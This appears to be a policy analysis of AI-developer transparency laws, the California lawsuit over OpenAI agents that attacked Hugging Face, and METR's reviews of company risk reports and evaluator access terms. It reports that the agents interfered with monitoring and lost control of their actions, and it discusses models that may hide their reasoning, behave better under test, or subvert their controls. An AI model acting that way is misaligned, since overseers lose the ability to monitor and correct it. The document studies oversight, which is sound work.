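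The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is still legally unclear what would count as breaking one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's model, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. The office could eventually have staff who can question the reports it receives, which matters more than a shorter deadline if the reports are vague.

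Both laws depend heavily on commitments that developers write and can revise themselves. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of companies' safety frameworks and compared each change with the company's own account of the revision. For 64% of the material changes, the account did not identify which commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, it did not even mention the general type of commitment. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies left 70% of these unannounced, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened one.

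An AI model did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The gap in the law is easier to confirm. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a materially changed framework and a justification, but does not require a list of the changes. A company could truthfully say it had updated its framework to reflect better science without mentioning a test it no longer promised to run. The EU's Code of Practice, under which developers send updates to a regulator, has the same gap. Publishing a marked-up copy would close this gap with almost no extra work. Anthropic has published one with each revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

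### How the incidents of 2026 became public

The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI, METR and Redwood published detailed reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

That is quick by the standards of drug companies or banks. But the case is a weak test of voluntary publication, because the victim had already gone public and OpenAI had little reason to expect its role to stay secret for long. Incidents that no outsider notices are a better test, but much less is known about them.

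Most public information about the number of loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI comes from a lawsuit. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta describing the July attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI reported these cases itself, and the figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

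The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models gained access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June, five months before the state filed suit. OpenAI may have told the affected organisations much sooner than that, since it said in October that it had notified them and published its findings. The figure of 80 became public through a prosecutor's filing, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had volunteered it or supplied it in response to an investigative subpoena that Bonta's office served in October.

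Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an allegation that the extent of the violations is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

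OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the news agency that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He described the company's response to the July attack as "extensive and transparent", and cited its technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit is the most prominent enforcement action so far over an AI developer's safety practices. Its two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on laws that long predate advanced AI, not on SB 53. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but the ordered changes and lost profits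 could cost OpenAI far more.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without comparable counts from other developers. OpenAI may have had more failures than its rivals, looked harder for them or used a broader definition of losing control. If Pusateri is right that every major lab has the same problem, the public needs each of them to count failures in the same way. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires developers to publish such a count.

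### What companies should share

METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) proposes fuller disclosure. It sets out areas where the public or officials need information about risk and lists specific technical questions that developers could answer. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR wants developers to share more about how they train their models and what those models can do, even if they never release them. Developers could give some answers to government bodies, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary instead of publishing them.

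Other proposals specify in more detail who should receive which information. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers share information about training methods and upcoming models only with government. They would share test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards with government, independent experts and any other developers that reported their own. This rule would give companies a reason to take part and ease the difficulty Cotra describes in getting rivals to exchange evidence. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two categories are hard to separate, because a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

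Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers answer questions about the models they use internally, such as how long the models work without human direction, what share of the models' changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested if a model can fool its monitors. Developers would publish summary answers and give sensitive details to auditors and regulators. They could publish some information, such as how an internal model relates to public ones, after a short delay. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries cannot remove a company's fear of what a regulator might think of the details.

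The main objection to compulsory disclosure, which METR itself acknowledges, is that a developer that has to report the risks it finds may decide not to look for them. SB 53 largely lets developers choose their own tests. Fining a company for breaking its framework also gives it a reason to promise less, although Zhu's figures do not show that the law caused frameworks to weaken.

The California case may strengthen the objection. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that internal agents had been able to interfere with its monitoring, and a research report a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise. If the company had never investigated either question, Bonta would have had less to cite, and other developers' lawyers will presumably notice this. But the state also accuses OpenAI of saying too little, so a developer cannot assume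 that silence is safer.

Besides requiring certain tests, lawmakers could penalise a missing test more heavily than a bad result. They could also treat developers that promptly report an incident as leniently as the FAA treats pilots who do the same. Developers would still be liable for harm to others and for anything they conceal.

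## Outside reviews of unpublished evidence at AI companies

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published reviews that drew on evidence AI companies had kept private. These reviews are the closest equivalent in AI to comparing journal articles with regulators' files, because METR often read a company's confidential text and then commented on the public one. A careful reader could have raised most of the objections in METR's early reviews from the public text alone, but this was no longer true of its reviews by November 2026.

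### The pilot of October 2025

Anthropic's summer 2025 pilot report assessed the risk of sabotage, in which its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also gave METR a draft critique by one of its own teams and sample data from earlier tests. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on and asked the company to confirm them. It followed up on some of the answers and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

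METR published the checklist but not Anthropic's replies, so readers had to trust METR's reading of them. METR had used a similar checklist in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5, and some details of that checklist also stayed private. Lucas Sato of METR wrote on the forum LessWrong that the other cuts to that evaluation were some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none had affected METR's conclusions.

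Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions in the sabotage report as well as its argument. METR considered how much the company had cut, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they affected any point on which METR disagreed. The cuts were small and covered the filtering of training data, training methods, differences between generations of models, and the state of internal research. Anthropic marked each one in the text. METR found them justified on balance.

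Only two redacted items mattered to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4, and the other was a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that both should stay private but recommended that Anthropic summarise them. The final report stated that the company had shared this information with METR.

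METR agreed that the risk was low but doubted parts of the argument. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that Anthropic had not specified how complex, and that the model might pursue bad aims without spelling them out in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic also took the fact that malicious instructions easily tricked the model as a sign that it was unreliable at difficult work, which METR thought was barely evidence. A careful outsider could have made these objections, since they concern reasoning that Anthropic published. METR's access to the redacted material was more useful for ruling out worse problems there.

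METR's review also improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. This was good for safety, but the public never saw the weaker version of Anthropic's argument.

### Sound conclusions, weak arguments

METR made such changes easier to see in its next review, which covered a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote separate reviews of the version it received in February 2026 and a revised version from March, and told readers to prefer the review of the original.

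The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR (2026) noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It thought that publishing the passages would harm Anthropic without much improving public understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about some of the information in one of them. Outsiders could not have checked the labels without seeing the hidden text. The EMA similarly checks drug companies' redactions, but it can also overrule them.

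METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6's own misbehaviour was very low but not negligible. Its main doubt was about Anthropic's alignment tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

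Public experience mattered even more in May 2026, when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the company's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model had a small sample and overly coarse answer options, and the company counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do the whole job alone.

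An outsider could have noticed the small sample and the gap in the argument, but finding the miscounted answer presumably required seeing the survey responses. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. METR accepted it because of its own later tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research.

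In both reviews, evidence from outside the confidential file helped persuade METR that the company was right. That evidence accumulates only once a model is in public use, so a reviewer of a model that a company uses only internally would not have it.

The February section also showed a weakness in redaction statements. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had not asked for comment on specific redactions in that section. But the section relied heavily on unpublished internal tests, monitoring and survey results, and METR did not examine whether leaving them out was appropriate. A company can avoid redactions by leaving details out of its report, so a report with no redactions may give readers less information than one with several. Evaluators could guard against this by listing all the unpublished evidence behind each conclusion, whether or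 not the company had redacted it.

### Four companies and one incident

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 was its own assessment of four companies, not a review of a company's argument. According to METR's description, carried in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, and METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the report.

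In its redaction statement, METR reported no important omissions beyond those noted in the text, which is reassuring about the general findings. But METR deliberately made the report hard to use for comparisons, so readers will not learn from it which company controls its AI agents best. METR may have told one company privately that its controls were poor, and the public would not know. The four companies might well have refused to take part on other terms.

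In August METR conducted what it describes as a brief independent investigation of the behaviour, reasoning and collaboration of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Updates* lists a July piece on the questions that outside investigators should answer after an incident, the access they might need and how they should share their findings.

Readers could judge the Hugging Face investigation better than most of METR's other work because they could compare it with the reports by OpenAI and Redwood and with the victim's disclosure. Readers of a company's risk report usually have no such sources to compare it with.

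### Anthropic's August report and the factor of two

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, says the report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. The report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, a filter for dangerous requests, that the company had not noticed earlier. It also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

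Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also explained a change to the company's threshold for automated research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor all activity in its AI development. Whether research has sped up by a factor of 1.9 or 2.1 therefore determines whether the company has to keep these promises yet, though the difference may matter little to the danger.

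Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed the public report's claim to investors as a belief that AI assistance had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

The public and private versions differ mainly in how much doubt they express. If a company's best estimate is 1.97 and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would lower that chance, and 1.97 came from a single indicator. Even so, the private evidence supported something like "probably not yet, but we may already be there", which Anthropic could have published without giving competitors anything to copy.

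METR concluded that the public text understated the acceleration and that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. Nobody could have established either point from the public text.

METR also published the correction late, on 5 November, twelve weeks after the risk report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training two more models by then. A reviewer with access to the private draft could have objected to the sentence before publication, as METR did with parts of the 2025 pilot report.

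### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's main assessment of AI research at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believed to be the company's best informed on the subject, met frequently with METR's team. According to thezvi's extracts, they also collected data and did analysis for the project. METR could form its own conclusions, but it relied on Anthropic for some of the analysis as well as the evidence.

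The most important published evidence is a trend in Anthropic's index, which combines its models' results on many tests. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

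METR based its overall judgment that progress was twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025 on more than the index. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the speedup, and its best guess was that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, such as a shortage of data or computing power. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions kept METR from estimating the acceleration in more detail, and that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

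The published report therefore gives a distorted picture of the evidence. In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. The report includes this figure but leaves out most of the evidence that METR found more informative.

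METR's table of the evidence it could and could not discuss helps with this problem. Readers can use it to separate conclusions that rest on published data from those that depend mainly on trusting METR. A regulator or congressional committee could also use it to decide which records to request. But a description of undisclosed evidence is not enough to check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly.

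A dispute over the test scores shows how much the unpublished evidence matters. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the model Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. With that jump removed, the trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the part of its analysis Anthropic had not redacted. METR said the redacted evidence had made it take the doubling more seriously.

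Ord cannot answer evidence he has not seen, and other readers have to decide how far to trust METR. Suppose a reader initially thinks 1.4 and 1.9 are equally likely. If METR would report that the unpublished evidence supports 1.9 80% of the time when the truth was 1.9, and 20% of the time when it was 1.4, the reader should put the chance of 1.9 at 80%. But if METR would mistakenly report such support 60% of the time when the truth was 1.4, the chance is only 57%. The public report gives readers little basis for choosing between these error rates.

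METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but cautioned that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers of the redacted report have less information than METR had while its understanding was still changing.

Outsiders could still run some checks using what Anthropic released. METR reran the analysis with different statistical methods and sets of tests, and almost every version gave a rate of about two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result when he checked it against public data, but Rodriguez reports that the check convinced him. However, comparisons with rival companies' models show a smaller acceleration. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its models were less closely tuned to the tests.

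The report also persuaded some specialists despite its gaps. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher who had expected a much smaller speedup in 2026, said he had been seriously wrong. His change of mind supports the case for delegating review to expert auditors, at least for readers who already know and respect the auditor. A legislator or a member of the public would find it harder to know how much to trust METR's judgment.

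### McCandlish's defence of the redactions

In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish gave a commercial reason and a safety reason for the redactions. He called the decision a tradeoff and said he thought Anthropic had made the right choice but was still assessing it. He stressed that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his.

His argument is strong for training methods. People who worry about rapid progress have as much reason as Anthropic to keep those methods from its rivals. The argument is weaker for evidence about how fast progress is and how sure anyone can be of it. Anthropic let METR announce that progress had doubled, that AI was the main cause and that no serious bottleneck was in sight, so a rival deciding whether to invest in automated research already has the most encouraging information. Much of the remaining evidence's value is in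 testing whether those statements are true.

Some records, such as a graph of training efficiency, probably serve both purposes. But according to Infobae, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. McCandlish's explanation also does not establish that every cut was necessary. Anthropic decided what to cut, and no outside body separated the recipes from the measurements.

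METR also said less than before about whether the redactions were reasonable. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to state publicly whether it agreed with the reasons for each type of redaction. The notice on the November report mentions only a right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR disclosed both, and quoted Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. An explicit opinion on whether the redactions were justified would have been much more useful in November than in 2025, when they were minor.

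To Anthropic's credit, the redactions did not hide METR's main conclusions, including the criticism of the August report. But this is an imperfect test of Anthropic's willingness to publish bad news, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may have welcomed the finding that its models were improving twice as fast.

Confidential sharing also carries risks for developers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds the training records of several competing companies would be an attractive target, so developers have a fair reason to keep some files on their own premises.

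McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, covering the speed of its progress, its position under its safety policy and new precautions. Anthropic soon addressed one of these topics in the filing for its share sale. Rodriguez reports that the company now says it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. On its response, the company said in the filing only that it was evaluating the implications. An analysis by Anthropic could reduce the public's dependence on METR if it released some of the missing evidence, but conclusions alone would give readers a second opinion from an interested party.

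### What readers could have found for themselves

| Review | Access | Redactions and what METR said about them | METR's view | Could a public reader have found the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report (October 2025) | Full text, internal critique, written answers, interviews | Small cuts; justified on balance; two items material | Risk low, but doubts about hidden reasoning | Mostly |
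| Opus 4.6 sabotage report (March 2026) | Full text and other materials | Five cuts; broadly reasonable, with some labels inexact | Risk very low, but alignment tests may miss problems | Partly |
| February report on automated research (May 2026) | Some unpublished evidence | No specific cuts to review; METR did not assess what Anthropic left out | Risk very low, but the report failed to show it | Mostly, except the miscounted answer |
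| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Internal models and unpublished evidence at four companies | Nothing important missing beyond gaps noted in the text | METR's own assessment | Not differences between companies |
| Hugging Face investigation (August 2026) | Evidence on the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration | METR withheld its prompts and code | METR's own findings | Partly, by comparing three reports |
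| August report on automated research (November 2026) | Private version and extensive internal data | METR described all the important cuts | Risk low, but threshold plausibly crossed and acceleration understated | No |
| Assessment of research at Anthropic (November 2026) | Training data, unreleased models' scores, about 15 interviews | Most of the most informative evidence removed | Progress about twice as fast, mainly because of AI | Only the trend in test scores |

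METR's access grew much more over this period than the public's did. The early reviews mostly tested a written argument that anyone could read, while the November reports tested measurements of the company itself that only insiders had. Reviewers with more access will find more important evidence, but also more that the company does not want to publish, so the public can become more dependent on the reviewer.

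Seven reviews by one organisation are a small sample, and five of them concern a single company. Anthropic has allowed unusually detailed scrutiny, so its record may be better than that of developers who have allowed less. METR may also have missed important problems. Researchers could check the journals' accounts of antidepressant trials against the FDA's files, but no other team has yet published a review of the evidence METR saw.

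### Reviewing under a veto

A company can influence a review in ways other than formal redaction. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR made small changes, mostly to wording and clarity, and reported that none of its conclusions had changed.

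This candid statement tells readers more than a note that Anthropic had redacted nothing, but it can describe only the changes made after METR had written a draft. Reviewers who know that a company can block their work may, perhaps without noticing, choose milder words from the start or leave out a criticism they expect to cause a dispute. Publishing the company's requests for changes alongside the final text would reveal pressure during editing, but not this earlier caution.

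A veto also makes the published record hard to interpret. In each of the four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in the table, METR ended up agreeing that the risk was low or very low. Anthropic may have been right each time, but readers would see the same record if a company blocked every review that disagreed, just as doctors once saw mostly successful antidepressant trials. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, and the May review appeared even though it called the company's evidence inadequate.

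Evaluators could remove most of this doubt by announcing each review when it begins, so outsiders would notice if no report followed. Removing the veto would be more direct. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR employees who began working inside Anthropic in October can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

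## Who decides what private evaluators may publish

In October 2026, after weeks of talks between AI companies and evaluators, METR won the right to publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights, and the four organisations that OpenAI admitted a month later work under narrower terms. Private contracts set these terms, so the contracts are the best available evidence of how independent a private audit can be.

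### From promise to contract

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic and give evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". In an open letter the same month, evaluators called for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

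In private, the companies were asking for much more control, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters for an article in The Indian Express. As late as 5 October, these people said, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened in some of the talks.

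Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither reply rules out the account, because Anthropic did claim a right to approve some reports, and a company that can redact widely may not need to approve the rest.

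OpenAI had also published seven principles for outside assessment in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one of them gives the company time to fix problems that assessors find before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but it makes less sense for a finding that a company has underestimated a risk, because there is nothing to patch and the public is left with the wrong estimate in the meantime.

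An evaluator may also censor itself to keep its access. OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack, and the two organisations changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company commented. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction choices reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Readers cannot measure the effect of that worry from a redaction statement. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

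### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced three levels of access for evaluators, according to Reuters. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact their reports, but the evaluators can challenge the redactions in public. The third level adds access similar to an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator Anthropic has announced at this level.

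METR can say openly that it disagrees with a redaction, provided it does not reveal what the passage contained. This is a stronger right than being allowed to note that a redaction exists. But METR cannot overrule a redaction, whereas the EMA can overrule those a drug company makes.

SecureBio is at the first level for its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards. It is reasonable to test a new evaluator's competence and security before trusting it with sensitive files. But Anthropic alone decides whether an evaluator moves up a level, so an evaluator hoping to move up has a reason to avoid a dispute with Anthropic. An independent accreditation body could make that decision with less of a conflict of interest.

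### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November.

Apollo's assignment is the longest of those with a published length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for subversion, meaning attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will see relevant code, data and training results, and can query partly trained versions of models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI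 can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

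In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and it can test versions of the model from different stages and read the monitoring records. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the assessment's scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed in October.

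Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make models safer, but it is closer to engineering help than to an audit.

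The table compares the three agreements with the fullest published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, much like the company's own risk staff, with some exclusions | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and documents |
| Control over people | Anthropic encourages staff to talk | OpenAI selects interviewees; Apollo can suggest some | OpenAI approves Transluce's team |
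| Right to publish | Without approval | Two reports with independent conclusions | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to describe redactions | Can question them publicly | Can explain their effect on conclusions and on readers | Can say whether they meaningfully affected conclusions |

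Transluce has editorial control over its report, but its agreement with OpenAI limits the evidence it can publish. OpenAI can ask it to remove "other non-public information", which could describe almost everything an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If its staff found that an internal model deceived its testers and the released models did not, the public report would have to omit the deception, and readers could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the problem was absent.

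The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings and can also hear disputes over access and redactions. The committee is a better recipient than the managers whose work Transluce is reviewing, and it may be able to demand changes. But it is part of the foundation's board, so no regulator or other outsider receives the full text under this arrangement.

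OpenAI's terms had been stricter in the summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise from 21 July to 11 August, for which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI received a 61-page report that included several new vulnerabilities, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. It is easy to defend keeping a working exploit secret, but much harder to defend hiding whether the company has cut anything, because knowing that a cut exists doesn't show a reader how to attack the system.

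### How far OpenAI's access falls short

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access to OpenAI was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI responded in the same report that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models most important for judging key safety claims.

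Some of the evaluators agree with the critics about the facts. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that serious outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. It pointed out that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests on a finished model could not have caught it. Apollo's own agreement lets it study training and internal use, which is a real improvement on testing a finished product but falls short of the standard Apollo had set seven weeks before.

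Apollo's assignment looks closest to AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, since it lasts months and includes partial access to internal systems. Even that rating may be too high, because the assignment covers one type of risk and OpenAI chooses the interviewees. Audits at this level are poor at catching deliberate concealment. Slack messages would help assessors detect it because employees write them to one another for their own purposes, unlike documents they prepare for an assessor.

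OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company plans more embedded work in the longer term. Transluce says the two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Starting small is defensible when neither side has done this before. But OpenAI has not set a date for meeting the pledge, which makes it harder to believe that the pledge still stands. Mowshowitz notes that the company linked the agreements to its promises under the White House document and did not mention Altman's pledge.

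### What employees can tell an evaluator

Apollo cannot publish something it learned by talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a monitoring system had failed for a week, Apollo could look for evidence in the records it is allowed to see, and report the failure if it found enough. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the failure in writing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

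The rule has a fair purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts, and an evaluator who published a casual remark as fact could mislead readers and harm the company unjustly. But the rule gives OpenAI the most influence where Apollo's access is weakest. If the monitor failed outside the models and dates in the agreement, Apollo probably couldn't confirm the failure itself, so its report would depend on the cooperation of the company at fault.

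OpenAI employees also have little privacy when they speak to Apollo. OpenAI selects the people Apollo can interview, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. An evaluator who already knows whom to ask for can use that option, but it gives an engineer no way to report a problem without the company finding out. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

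This matters more because of a dispute that began a few weeks earlier. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the company's response. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

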